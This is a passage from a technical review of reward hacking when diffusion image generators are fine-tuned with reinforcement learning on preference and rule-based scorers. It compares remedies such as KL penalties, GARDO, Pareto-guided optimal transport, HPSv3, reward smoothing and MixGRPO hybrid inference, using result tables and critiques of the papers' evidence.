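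Both methods update their reference model during training, which lets the tuned model drift. CRD therefore adds a second KL penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original generator, sampled with guidance. Zhu and colleagues multiply the strength of this penalty by the image's raw reward, so it barely restricts failed images and is strongest for high-scoring ones, where reward hacking is most likely.

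When trained on the text reward alone, DiffusionNFT reached 0.97 accuracy, but its ImageReward score fell from 0.87 to −0.81. CRD reached 0.92 accuracy, and its ImageReward score stayed at 0.87. With GenEval as the reward, the two methods scored 0.92 and 0.93, and ImageReward was 0.63 for DiffusionNFT and 0.98 for CRD. The GenEval comparison is fairer because the two models reached nearly the same reward.

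Zhu and colleagues also report a mixture, but the rows of their comparison don't share a training reward:

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Trained on | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 22.34 | 27.99 | 0.279 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL | PickScore | 23.41 | – | – | 6.15 | 1.24 |
| Flow-GRPO, with KL | PickScore | 23.31 | 27.81 | 0.315 | 5.92 | 1.28 |
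| DiffusionNFT | Several scorers | 23.61 | 28.80 | 0.344 | 6.04 | 1.46 |
| CRD | PickScore, CLIP, HPSv2.1 | 23.27 | 29.63 | 0.321 | 5.70 | 1.35 |

CRD's CLIP score is almost two points higher than Flow-GRPO's, but CRD trained on CLIP and Flow-GRPO didn't, so the gap is weak evidence that CRD's method follows prompts better. Only the aesthetic score and ImageReward are held out for both models, and each model scores higher on one of them. DiffusionNFT beats CRD on both metrics, so CRD's extra restraint brought no visible benefit here.

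CRD's mixture contains no rule-based reward, so its results can't show whether a model can learn to count objects while keeping its images attractive. Mao and colleagues tested two mixtures that bear more directly on this. One combined PickScore with the text reward. Text accuracy reached 0.91, the same as with the text reward alone, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the untuned model's 21.70 and well below the 22.82 reached by training on PickScore alone. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing the reward weights. If they added the raw scores, the text reward would also have dominated because its scores vary more.

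The other mixture worked much better. It combined the text reward with the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference image for the same prompt:

R = λ · text reward + (1 − λ) · similarity to the reference image

Text accuracy was again 0.91, and expert evaluators preferred the aesthetics of its images to those of a model trained on the text reward alone in 85.3% of comparisons. This is good evidence that a second reward can prevent damage to aesthetics without lowering the rule-based score. However, the reference images came from Qwen-Image, a different generator, so the tuned model was partly learning to imitate that generator's images. The result doesn't show that an ordinary preference score would have worked as well.

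### The dispute over the KL penalty

Flow-GRPO uses a KL penalty to limit hacking, but Liang and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem. In their experiments, the penalty slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking at comparable rewards, which suggests that the penalty mainly delays hacking. However, Liang and colleagues give no measurements for this comparison, and the Flow-GRPO results that Zhu and colleagues reproduce suggest otherwise.

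| Flow-GRPO trained on | Training reward | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval, with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Text reward, no KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Text reward, with KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |

With the penalty, all the held-out scores are clearly better at nearly the same reward. ImageReward and PickScore end above the untuned model's 0.87 and 22.34, while the aesthetic score stays slightly below the untuned model's 5.39.

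He and colleagues' tests of DiffusionNFT gave similar but less favourable results. Without the penalty, it reached 0.94 on GenEval in 400 steps, but HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 5.66. With the penalty, it needed 1,200 steps to reach 0.90, and HPSv3 was 10.04. However, the aesthetic score still fell from 5.07 to 4.55, and diversity fell from 21.8 to 13.7.

The formula for p* suggests why the penalty can help with rule-based rewards in particular. Suppose the original model draws a detailed scene nine times as often as a bare one, and both get full marks. The equal rewards cancel in the ratio of their probabilities, so a fully trained model with a KL penalty still draws detailed scenes nine times as often. Without the penalty, nothing in the training objective preserves that ratio. The protection weakens if bare scenes score even slightly higher. If bare scenes score 1.0 and detailed scenes 0.9,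 the relative probability of bare scenes rises by a factor of exp(0.1/β). At β = 0.05 that factor is about 7, and detailed scenes remain slightly more common. At β = 0.02 it is about 148, and bare scenes become about 16 times as common as detailed ones.

Liang and colleagues may also have seen little benefit from the KL penalty because of their reference model. They disabled guidance in all their experiments, and an unguided generator makes much weaker images. Zhu and colleagues warn that a strong penalty towards an unguided model can pull the tuned model towards poor images, so they use the guided model as the reference. Nobody has tested whether this explains the disagreement. The measured results so far suggest that a KL penalty reduces hacking at equal reward but doesn't always prevent it.

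A penalty slows training. In *GRPO-Guard*'s tests on the text reward, a penalty of 0.04 substantially slowed Flow-GRPO, and Mao and colleagues' penalised run reached an accuracy of only 0.80. A strong penalty can also keep the model from learning something new. In a test by He and colleagues, the model was trained on prompts for one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model got right 1% of the time. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 28% without a penalty, 27% with β = 0.01 and only 9% with β = 0.04.

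### GARDO: penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO is He and colleagues' attempt to keep the protection without the delay. It trains on one reward and uses two other scorers, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, to decide which images that reward has probably overrated. In the main experiments, each training step works as follows:

1. The model generates 24 images for a prompt, and the training reward gives each an advantage, as in GRPO.
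2. Every positive advantage is multiplied by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured on the features of a vision model, DINOv3. If two images both have an advantage of 1.0 and their distances are 0.30 and 0.05, the unusual one keeps 0.30 and the near-duplicate 0.05. Negative advantages don't change, so a bad image gains nothing by being unusual.
3. GARDO computes each image's win rate on all three scorers. The image's uncertainty is its win rate on the training reward minus its average win rate on the other two.
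4. The KL penalty applies only to the most uncertain images, about 10% at first. This share grows when uncertainty rises above its recent range and shrinks when it falls below.
5. The current model replaces the reference model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 steps at the latest. This keeps the penalty from holding the model to an outdated standard.

Suppose an image beats 90% of the others on the text reward but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 40% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, where 0.3 is the average of the two lower values, and it will probably receive the penalty.

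The table shows the results of 2,000 steps on GenEval. The run with an ordinary KL penalty used β = 0.01 and didn't divide advantages by their standard deviation.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 15.60 |
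| GRPO, ordinary KL | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without step 2 | 0.95 | 22.10 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 24.95 |

GARDO matches the GenEval score of the unpenalised run and avoids most of that run's damage. The GARDO paper counts all five scorers to the right of GenEval as unseen, but the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward choose which images to penalise, so they aren't fully held out. Both scores end above the untuned model's. Of the three scorers not used in training, CLIP rises, while PickScore and HPSv3 fall slightly. The ordinary penalty gives better PickScore and HPSv3 results but a much lower GenEval score. Since the published Flow-GRPO run with a KL penalty also reached 0.95 on GenEval without lowering PickScore, GARDO's main benefit may be speed.

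He and colleagues also tested the simpler change of not dividing advantages by the standard deviation, which addresses the illusory advantage that Wang and colleagues described. The change raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91 in the unpenalised GenEval run, so magnified score differences can explain little of the hacking there.

The GARDO paper also compares its method with a true mixture that weights the text reward at 0.8 and the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward at 0.1 each. Text accuracy rose much more slowly with the mixture, which supports the paper's claim about efficiency. However, the paper shows only the reward curves for this comparison, so it is unclear which model made better pictures.

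### When all the scorers are wrong together

GARDO relies on disagreement between scorers to detect errors, so it cannot detect an error that all three share. If an image beats 90% of the others on the training reward, 90% on the aesthetic score and 80% on ImageReward, its uncertainty is only 0.05, and it will probably not be penalised even if it contains an obvious fault. This is a realistic risk, since the aesthetic predictor scored the faulty image higher in most of Hong and colleagues' test pairs.

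The moving reference could make such an error worse. Zhu and colleagues show that if training fully succeeds in each of K rounds, and each round's result becomes the next reference, the final model is

p_K(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(K · r(x)/β)

where p_0 is the original generator. After 20 rounds, the effect is the same as dividing the penalty's strength by 20. Real training doesn't reach the ideal result in each round, so the formula overstates the speed, but the direction is the same. In one of Zhu and colleagues' own runs, a reference that followed the model too quickly led to plain text on flat backgrounds. GARDO resets its reference at least every 100 steps and has no fixed anchor to the original model, so an exploit that all its scorers approve of would gradually become part of the reference. He and colleagues don't test this case.

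A scorer that is updated during training might catch such an exploit. Mao and colleagues trained on PickScore and, whenever generated images outscored the reference images on average, retrained the scorer to tell the two apart. Expert evaluators preferred the resulting model's image quality to ordinary Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons. However, the scorer can correct only faults that the reference images don't share.

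## Weighted sums when prompts have different attainable scores: the Pareto-front method

The highest score a good image can reach depends on the prompt. A scorer that likes detail may rate the best picture of a plain white circle below an ordinary picture of a crowded market. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a root cause of reward hacking. In their view, a weighted sum sets one target for all prompts, and where the attainable score is low, the model can approach that target only by exploiting the scorers. Adding scorers or changing the weights wouldn't help, because every prompt would still share one target.

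They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which needs only four denoising steps, with gradients from CLIP, HPS and two other scorers. The same team had built those two a year earlier and described them in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). ICT (image-contained-text) measures how fully an image shows what the prompt describes and is meant not to penalise extra detail. HP (high preference) rates the image without using the prompt.

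### Whether a shared target causes hacking

Ba and colleagues write the usual training loss as

L = C − (w_1 · R_1 + … + w_K · R_K)

where R_1 to R_K are the scores, w_1 to w_K are their weights and C is a constant that stands for the highest attainable total. Training follows the gradient of this loss, and the gradient of a constant is zero. Setting C to 1 or to 1,000 therefore produces exactly the same model. The loss has no target at all in practice. It asks for a higher total on every prompt, however high the total already is.

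The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't resolve this. It defines an image as hacked if at least one of its scores is higher than any acceptable image for that prompt could get and people would rate it below the worst acceptable image. According to the proof, C is higher than the best total among acceptable images for some prompts, so training pushes the total above that maximum. At least one score then exceeds its own maximum, and quality falls below the acceptable minimum.

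The proof assumes that quality falls. This amounts to saying that the scorers overrate some bad images and that training will find them, which is what the proof needed to explain. Differences between prompts play no part in that step, since the loss would push past the ceiling in the same way if every prompt had the same one. The step from the total to a single score also has a gap, because the total can exceed the best acceptable total when neither score exceeds its own ceiling. Suppose the acceptable images score either 9 and 1 or 1 and 9 on two equally weighted scorers. An image that scores 6 on both has a total of 12, above the best acceptable total of 10, but both scores are below their ceiling of 9.

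A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. If one prompt reaches its ceiling after 100 steps and another after 400, no single stopping point suits both, and a loss that stopped pulling at each prompt's own ceiling would help. A squared loss does this:

L = (T_1 − R_1)² + … + (T_K − R_K)²

where T_k is the target for scorer k on that prompt. The pull weakens as a score approaches its target and reverses beyond it. Ba and colleagues tested this loss as a baseline, with targets estimated from 50 images per prompt, and it did no better than an ordinary weighted sum on most of their measures. The argument also has less force for GRPO, where a prompt's general score level cancels out of the advantages.

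### Weak and strong scorers

Ba and colleagues also attribute hacking to some scorers being too inaccurate to optimise. They call CLIP and HPS weak because these scorers predicted human preferences with 60.3% and 72.9% accuracy, and ICT and HP strong because they reached 87.6% and 88.5%.

The results behind those averages differ greatly between kinds of test pair. The 2025 paper's test uses groups of three images. Two came from Pick-a-Pic, where a person had preferred one to the other. A newer generator made the third from a version of the prompt that a language model had rewritten to add detail, and the dataset always ranks this richer image first.

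| Scorer | Preferred over rejected image | Richer over preferred image | Richer over rejected image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| HPSv2 | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 72.9 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| ICT | 64.7 | 100 | 100 | 87.6 |
| HP | 65.0 | 100 | 100 | 88.5 |

On the pairs that people judged, ICT and HP are about as accurate as CLIP and clearly worse than PickScore. Their high averages come from always picking out the richer image, which they were trained to do. The test can't show whether they learned what people like about such images or only how the newer generator's output differs from the older pictures.

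A run on CLIP alone is better evidence that a weak scorer can do damage. Over 400 steps, CLIP rose by 7.3% while HPS fell by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. The conflict appeared late. At step 200, CLIP had gained 3.4% and the two preference scores had barely moved. Ba and colleagues conclude that the rewards can improve together at first but conflict near their limits. CLIP can still be useful in a mixture, since it worked well as a counterweight to HPS in the DanceGRPO experiments.

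In the same run, the changes that lowered the HP score raised the score from ICT, one of the two strong scorers, by 6.2%. The ICT model is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so it probably kept some of CLIP's errors.

### Moving images towards a frontier

The proposed method, PG-OT, replaces the weighted sum with a comparison of whole sets of scores. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high with every scorer and higher with at least one. The Pareto frontier for a prompt is the set of images that no other image dominates. Suppose the model makes four images for a prompt:

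| Image | Score 1 | Score 2 | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | none |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | none |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | A and B |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | A and B |

A and B form the frontier. Neither dominates the other, because each is better on one score. PG-OT trains the model so that images like C and D move towards the frontier, and it uses optimal transport to decide which image should move where. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to turn one set of points into another. The cost of a move here is the squared distance between the two sets of scores:

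| Matching | Cost of moving C | Cost of moving D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to A, D to B | 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20 | 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 | 0.225 |
| C to B, D to A | 0² + 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.7² + 0² = 0.49 | 0.425 |

The first matching has the lower cost, so C moves towards A and D towards B. In practice, a smoothing term blends in a little of the other matching. Training changes the generator to reduce the cost, and the pull on C falls to zero as its scores approach A's. The frontier affects the gradient, unlike C in the usual loss.

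In the offline phase, the frontier comes from 50 images per prompt that the untuned model generated before training. This took two hours, about 12% of the total training time. The best scores among these images are only a rough estimate of what a good image could score, but they are a safe target because the untuned model has not learned to exploit any scorer.

The online phase drops this safeguard. The current model generates many images for a prompt, and the method pulls each image's scores towards the average scores of the images that dominate it. Each calculation starts from a single image, so there is nothing to match. If the highest-scoring images have begun to exploit the scorers, the method will pull the other images towards the same exploits.

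### Removing a scorer when images collapse

To make the online phase safer, Ba and colleagues first remove scorers that damage the images. Every 100 steps, they show GPT-4o a picture from the original generator and examples of the damage each scorer typically causes. CLIP causes pixelated textures and blur, HPS over-saturation and vertical stripes, HP harsh edges and over-saturated colour transitions, and ICT overly smooth images without depth. If GPT-4o detects one of these patterns, the program removes the scorer responsible and restores an earlier checkpoint.

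In the reported run, GPT-4o identified HPS as the scorer at fault at step 200, and training resumed from step 100 with the other three scorers. At step 600, it identified CLIP, and training returned to step 500. The images remained stable up to step 800, when the online phase began with only ICT and HP. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and each check cost $0.015.

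Since all four scorers have a recognisable pattern of damage, the strong ones can evidently be hacked too. Ba and colleagues' own figures for one prompt raise a more serious doubt. Human experts judged that HPS had begun to cause hacking at step 200, and the team recorded the average scores of 50 images at several points in training:

| Scorer | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 0.784 | 0.873 | 0.866 |
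| HP | 0.7792 | 0.7802 | 0.7804 |
| CLIP | 0.288 | 0.220 | 0.159 |
| HPS | 0.256 | 0.245 | 0.224 |

As the images for this prompt got worse, the two strong scores rose, while the two weak ones, from the scorers that GPT-4o later removed, correctly fell. The drop in the HPS score is odd if the model was exploiting HPS. One prompt isn't conclusive, but it shows that higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee a more reliable reward during training.

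### How often all the scores improve

An average can rise because a few images improve a great deal while many get worse. Ba and colleagues therefore compare the tuned model's images with the original model's and count:

- the joint domination rate, JDR_K, which is the share of images that dominate the original on K scorers
- the joint collapse rate, JCR_K, which is the share that the original dominates on K scorers.

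If tuning had no effect and the scorers were unrelated, JDR_2 would be about 25%, and both JDR_4 and JCR_4 would be about 6%. The next table gives results on Parti-Prompts, a public set of test prompts. Its first two columns of figures show the percentages of images that beat the original on ICT and HP separately. JDR_2 covers those two scorers, and the ratios give the weights of ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS.

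| Training | ICT | HP | JDR_2 | JDR_4 | JCR_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 52.45 | 90.26 | 36.15 | 13.73 | 4.11 |
| HPS alone | 50.12 | 41.67 | 20.77 | 8.03 | 3.06 |
| Weighted sum, 1:1:1:1 | 51.10 | 52.08 | 26.59 | 12.68 | 3.19 |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 50.80 | 56.43 | 28.31 | 13.42 | 2.57 |
| Separate squared targets | 49.45 | 57.23 | 28.25 | 10.78 | 6.68 |
| PG-OT | 56.43 | 85.23 | 47.98 | 17.10 | 2.39 |

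PG-OT improved both ICT and HP on 47.98% of images, but all four scores on only 17.10%. About 80% of its images were better on some scores and worse on others. The 47.98% figure favours PG-OT because ICT and HP are the two scorers it kept optimising to the end. Its images beat the original on CLIP only 43.6% of the time.

Ba and colleagues report that PG-OT beats the best baseline, HP alone, by 11 points on JDR_2, but the figures for that baseline can't all be right. HP alone beat the original on ICT in 52.45% of images and on HP in 90.26%, so it must have won on both in at least 42.71%, yet the table gives 36.15%. If the two win rates are correct, PG-OT's lead is at most 5.3 points. It may be under one point, since JDR_2 in the other rows is close to the product of the two win rates, which would be 47.3% here. If the HP win rate is the misprint, the 11-point lead may be correct.

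The weighted sums may also have been weak baselines. HP's scores for one prompt typically differ by less than 0.001, while those of HPS differ by about 0.01. HPS therefore probably had far more influence than HP in the 2:3:2:3 mixture, even though their weights were equal. The model trained on that mixture beat the original on HPS in 86% of images but on HP in only 56%. Dividing each score by its usual spread would have made the comparison fairer. But scale doesn't explain everything, because ICT's scores vary the most and hardly improved.

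Results from scorers not used in training give some support for PG-OT. It had the highest average in the comparison on PickScore (22.82, against 22.74 before tuning), ImageReward (1.18 against 1.15) and the aesthetic score (6.36 against 6.28). The 2:3:2:3 mixture lowered PickScore to 22.68. PG-OT also beat that mixture when the team switched to Reward Feedback Learning, the method from *ImageReward*, with a JDR_4 of 13.5% against the mixture's 9.2%.

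Tests of the method's parts show where the improvement came from:

| Version | JDR_2 | JDR_4 | JCR_4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline frontier only | 34.07 | 7.35 | 7.23 |
| Online only | 21.51 | 9.38 | 4.04 |
| Offline frontier and GPT-4o checks | 38.54 | 14.89 | 4.29 |
| Full method | 47.98 | 17.10 | 2.39 |

With the offline frontier alone, JDR_4 is little better than chance and JCR_4 is higher than with any weighted sum. Adding the checks doubles JDR_4, even though they remove two of the four scorers it counts. Prompt-specific targets were evidently not enough to prevent damage, and much of the benefit came from dropping scorers and returning to an earlier checkpoint.

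### What people preferred

Ten annotators compared PG-OT's images with those of seven other models, using 300 random prompts from DiffusionDB. In each comparison, they saw the two images in random order and judged both prompt match and visual appeal.

| Compared with | PG-OT preferred |
|---|---|
| Original model | 76.34% |
| HP alone | 61.29% |
| HPS alone | 74.19% |
| Weighted sum, 2:3:2:3 | 79.57% |
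| Separate squared targets | 68.82% |

PG-OT's win rate of nearly 80% is against the weighted sum. It beat the weighted sum by a slightly larger margin than it beat the untuned model, which suggests that the weighted sum had not improved the images much, if at all. HP alone was a much stronger baseline.

Each of these percentages is a whole number out of 93 (79.57%, for example, is 74 out of 93). Each result therefore probably rests on 93 judgments, not 300, which would give the 61.29% a margin of error of about ten points. People probably did prefer PG-OT to HP alone, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The other win rates are far from 50%, even allowing for the small sample.

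### Scorers that penalise richer images

HP's strong performance on its own suggests that developers may gain more from a better scorer than from a better way to combine poor ones. In the 2025 paper, Ba and colleagues describe a fault they call the scoring paradox, which they consider common to scorers built on CLIP and BLIP. An image's score tends to fall when the image contains attractive detail that the prompt doesn't mention.

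Images generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo from detailed, rewritten prompts had a higher aesthetic score than those from ordinary prompts (6.78 against 6.56), but CLIP fell from 0.340 to 0.326, ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914 and BLIP's text-match score from 0.831 to 0.757. HPS and PickScore fell by less than 0.5%. The paradox is therefore clear for scorers that measure text match, but much weaker for two of the main preference scorers. Some of the fall may be justified, since a rewritten prompt can depart from the original request.

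Their explanation treats a CLIP score as roughly

information shared by image and prompt / √(information in prompt × information in image)

If the prompt contains 4 units of information and the image shows exactly those, the score is 4/√(4 × 4) = 1. If the image adds 12 units of detail, the score falls to 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.5, even though the image still shows everything in the prompt. This is more an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP compares embeddings and doesn't measure information directly. The analogy explains how a CLIP reward could lead to bare images once a generator follows prompts well.

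ICT's training labels cap text match. An ordinary image gets the label min(CLIP score / θ, 1), where θ is a threshold, and the richer image always gets 1. If θ were 0.30, a CLIP score of 0.24 would become 0.8, but 0.30 and 0.36 would both become 1, because a closer match to the prompt doesn't raise the label once the score reaches the threshold. PG-OT also uses a cap, but puts it in the training target rather than building it into the scorer as ICT does.

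When the generator was tuned on CLIP alone, training collapsed and its GenEval score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Tuning the same generator on ICT alone raised the score from 0.69 to 0.71. In a study with 300 prompts, ten annotators preferred the ICT-tuned model to the original in 56.2% of comparisons, and the HP-tuned model to the original in 70.9%.

The team also trained a model on the product of ICT and HP, which is high only when both scores are high. This model won 67.3% of comparisons with the original, slightly fewer than HP alone. Against a model tuned on PickScore, it won 71.4%, while HP alone won 61.7%. Combining the two good scorers had no consistent advantage over using the better one.

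### HPSv3 as a reward

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) improved a preference scorer by changing its training data and underlying network. They collected 1.17 million comparisons that include high-quality photographs and images from newer generators, and asked 9 to 19 people to choose for most pairs. They replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model. HPSv3 also estimates how uncertain each score is, so that disputed choices affect its training less.

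Accuracy on the new test set shows that neither main change was enough by itself:

| Network | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, built on CLIP | Old | 65.3% |
| CLIP | New | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Old | 66.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | New | 76.9% |

Without the uncertainty estimate, the last figure is 76.3%, so that part contributed little.

Ma and colleagues then used DanceGRPO to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 steps on HPSv2 and HPSv3 separately. The HPSv2 model often added accessories, light spots and objects that the prompt had not requested. With HPSv3, these additions were much rarer, and colours and lighting looked more natural. The evidence consists of sample images, and the two models may not have changed equally over the same number of steps. In Bu and colleagues' FLUX runs, however, training on HPSv3 alone still weakened prompt match.

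### Smoothing a scorer's errors

Retraining a scorer takes a lot of data. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) proposes RSA-FT, which leaves the scorer unchanged but makes some of its errors harder to exploit. Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image cause a large change in a network's output. If a high score disappears when the pixels change slightly, the score probably doesn't reflect image quality.

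RSA-FT therefore trains on the lowest score near an image:

r_smooth(x) = min r(x + δ), over all changes δ smaller than ρ

Suppose one image scores 0.35 but drops to 0.27 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.33 and drops only to 0.32. The first image has the higher ordinary reward, but the second has the higher smoothed reward. Searching every possible change would take too long, so Kim and Sim take one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. They do the same with the generator's weights, so that the score must also stay high when the model changes slightly.

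To test the idea, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured how far its scores dropped under such changes. Larger drops were associated with lower PickScore (a correlation of −0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67). But they took these measurements over the course of a training run, so anything else that changed steadily during training could produce a similar correlation.

The tuning results are more informative. The next table shows two newer generators tuned on HPS, with and without smoothing, using an existing gradient-based method called DRTune.

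| Generator and training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL, untuned | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| DRTune | 32.36 | 22.78 | 1.095 |
| DRTune with smoothing | 33.74 | 22.94 | 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, untuned | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| DRTune | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| DRTune with smoothing | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

Smoothing raised the two held-out scores in both cases, and on Stable Diffusion 3 it removed the small loss in PickScore. Kim and Sim also found gains on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Unlike a KL penalty, smoothing also raised the training score, so some of the held-out gains may come from more effective tuning. The paper's human study had 17 participants, and Kim and Sim say it was too small to be conclusive.

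Smoothing also helps when training on a mixture of reward models. Training with DRTune on HPS and PickScore gave an ImageReward score of 1.217. Adding the aesthetic predictor as a third scorer lowered it to 1.192, while smoothing the original two raised it to 1.259. With Reward Feedback Learning, adding the third scorer made almost no difference, and smoothing the two-scorer mixture raised ImageReward only from 1.197 to 1.207.

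The method should help most with scores that depend on tiny details of an image. It should help less with a general preference for saturated colour, because a garish picture stays garish when its pixels change slightly. Its score would hardly drop, so training on the smoothed reward would still favour it.

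## Handing generation back to the original model: hybrid inference in MixGRPO

Hybrid inference starts each image with the tuned model and finishes it with the original one. Unlike the remedies in the earlier sections, it doesn't change how the generator learns. Li and colleagues at Tencent and Peking University used it in MixGRPO, published in July 2025. In their main run, they trained FLUX.1-dev with several equally weighted preference scorers, including HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward, but reward hacking still appeared late in training. They attribute this to the scorers' limited ability to evaluate images.

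Scorers this similar probably make some of the same errors, and weighting them equally can't correct those. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that the usual way of adding noise during training leaves grain in the images, and that scorers such as PickScore and HPSv2.1 may then reward fine texture over coherent structure.

A presentation of *Flow-GRPO* recommends a KL penalty against reward hacking. Li and colleagues left the penalty out of the first version of MixGRPO because they thought it helped only to some extent and hybrid inference worked better. In later runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they used a small penalty (β = 0.001).

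### How the two models share the work

During training, MixGRPO generates 12 images per prompt from the same starting noise, using 25 denoising steps. It adds randomness in only four consecutive steps and updates the model only on those. This four-step window begins at the first step and moves one step later every 25 training iterations, for at most 300 iterations.

Hybrid inference begins after training. If sampling takes T steps and p_mix is the tuned model's share, the program does the following:

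1. It starts from random noise, as usual.
2. The tuned model performs the first p_mix × T steps.
3. The program passes the partly denoised image to the original model.
4. The original model performs the remaining (1 − p_mix) × T steps.

With 25 steps and p_mix = 80%, the tuned model performs 0.8 × 25 = 20 steps and the original model performs the other 5. The total doesn't change, but the program needs both sets of weights. A developer can try several values of p_mix on a finished model, whereas each new strength of KL penalty requires another training run.

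The revised MixGRPO paper contradicts itself about which steps have a high signal-to-noise ratio. It first assigns the low-ratio steps to the tuned model, then describes that model's initial steps as high-ratio. The ratio of image to noise in the flow blend is (1 − t)/t, which is about 0.11 near the start of generation (t = 0.9) and 4 near the end (t = 0.2). The early steps, which the tuned model performs, are therefore the low-ratio ones.

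### Scores at different handover points

Li and colleagues measured the results for six values of p_mix, the tuned model's share of the steps:

| Scorer | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.313 | 0.342 | 0.356 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.369 |
| PickScore | 0.226 | 0.233 | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| ImageReward | 1.089 | 1.372 | 1.539 | 1.598 | 1.610 | 1.607 |
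| UnifiedReward | 3.369 | 3.386 | 3.395 | 3.407 | 3.411 | 3.378 |

Li and colleagues chose 80% as the tuned model's share, judging that it gives the highest quality without over-optimisation. Their sample images show how the output changes as that share rises.

Using the tuned model for only the first 20% of the steps gives more than half of the total gain on HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward. Using it for the final 20% as well adds only 0.003 to HPSv2.1, leaves PickScore unchanged and slightly lowers ImageReward. UnifiedReward rises by 0.042 as the tuned model's share goes from 0% to 80%, then falls by 0.033 when the tuned model also performs the last steps.

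The training schedule may explain why the last steps contribute so little. The scores in the 80% column exactly match those Li and colleagues report for a run that moved the window every 20 iterations, so the table probably comes from that run. By iteration 300, the window would have reached only steps 15 to 18, or steps 12 to 15 with the standard interval of 25 iterations. In both cases, training never directly updated the model on the last five steps. The model still behaves differently there because it uses the same weights at every step. Handing those steps back to the original model may therefore remove a side effect of training while losing little of what the training was meant to teach.

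### How strong the evidence is

If reward hacking comes from the scorers' limits, as Li and colleagues say, the same scorers can't establish that hybrid inference has fixed it. According to the first version of the paper, the main run trained on all four scorers in the table, so none was held out. The revised version describes a closely related run that used only HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward. If the run in the table did the same, UnifiedReward was held out, and the drop in its score at 100% is better evidence of hacking.

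The case for exactly 80% is weak. The scores at 60% are nearly as good, and Li and colleagues tested nothing between 80% and 100%. They chose 80% based on these results and sample images, without having people compare the 80% and 100% versions. They don't report repeated runs, so differences of a few thousandths could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also infer hacking from training scores elsewhere. When the window moved every 30 iterations instead of every 25, HPSv2.1 fell from 0.367 to 0.350 and ImageReward from 1.629 to 1.589, which they interpret as over-optimisation at certain steps. But both were training rewards, which hacking should raise, so the fall may only mean that training worked less well. They similarly claim that starting each group from the same noise reduces hacking, because ImageReward was 1.629 with shared noise and 1.448 without it, but more successful hacking could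 also produce a higher training score.

The technique comes from a comment on GitHub. Li and colleagues cite the user yifan123, whose account hosts the Flow-GRPO code released by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025). The case for this form of hybrid inference depends mainly on the table above and the sample images, because a comment is not a controlled experiment.

### What the original model can repair

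Because layout forms early and texture late, the original model can replace the tuned model's fine texture but will usually keep its layout.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, illustrate the reason with a one-dimensional example. The possible "images" are numbers clustered around +1 and −1. The flow blend moves the centres of these clusters to 1 − t and −(1 − t) and adds noise with a standard deviation of t:

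| Noise level t | Distance between centres | Noise | Distance ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
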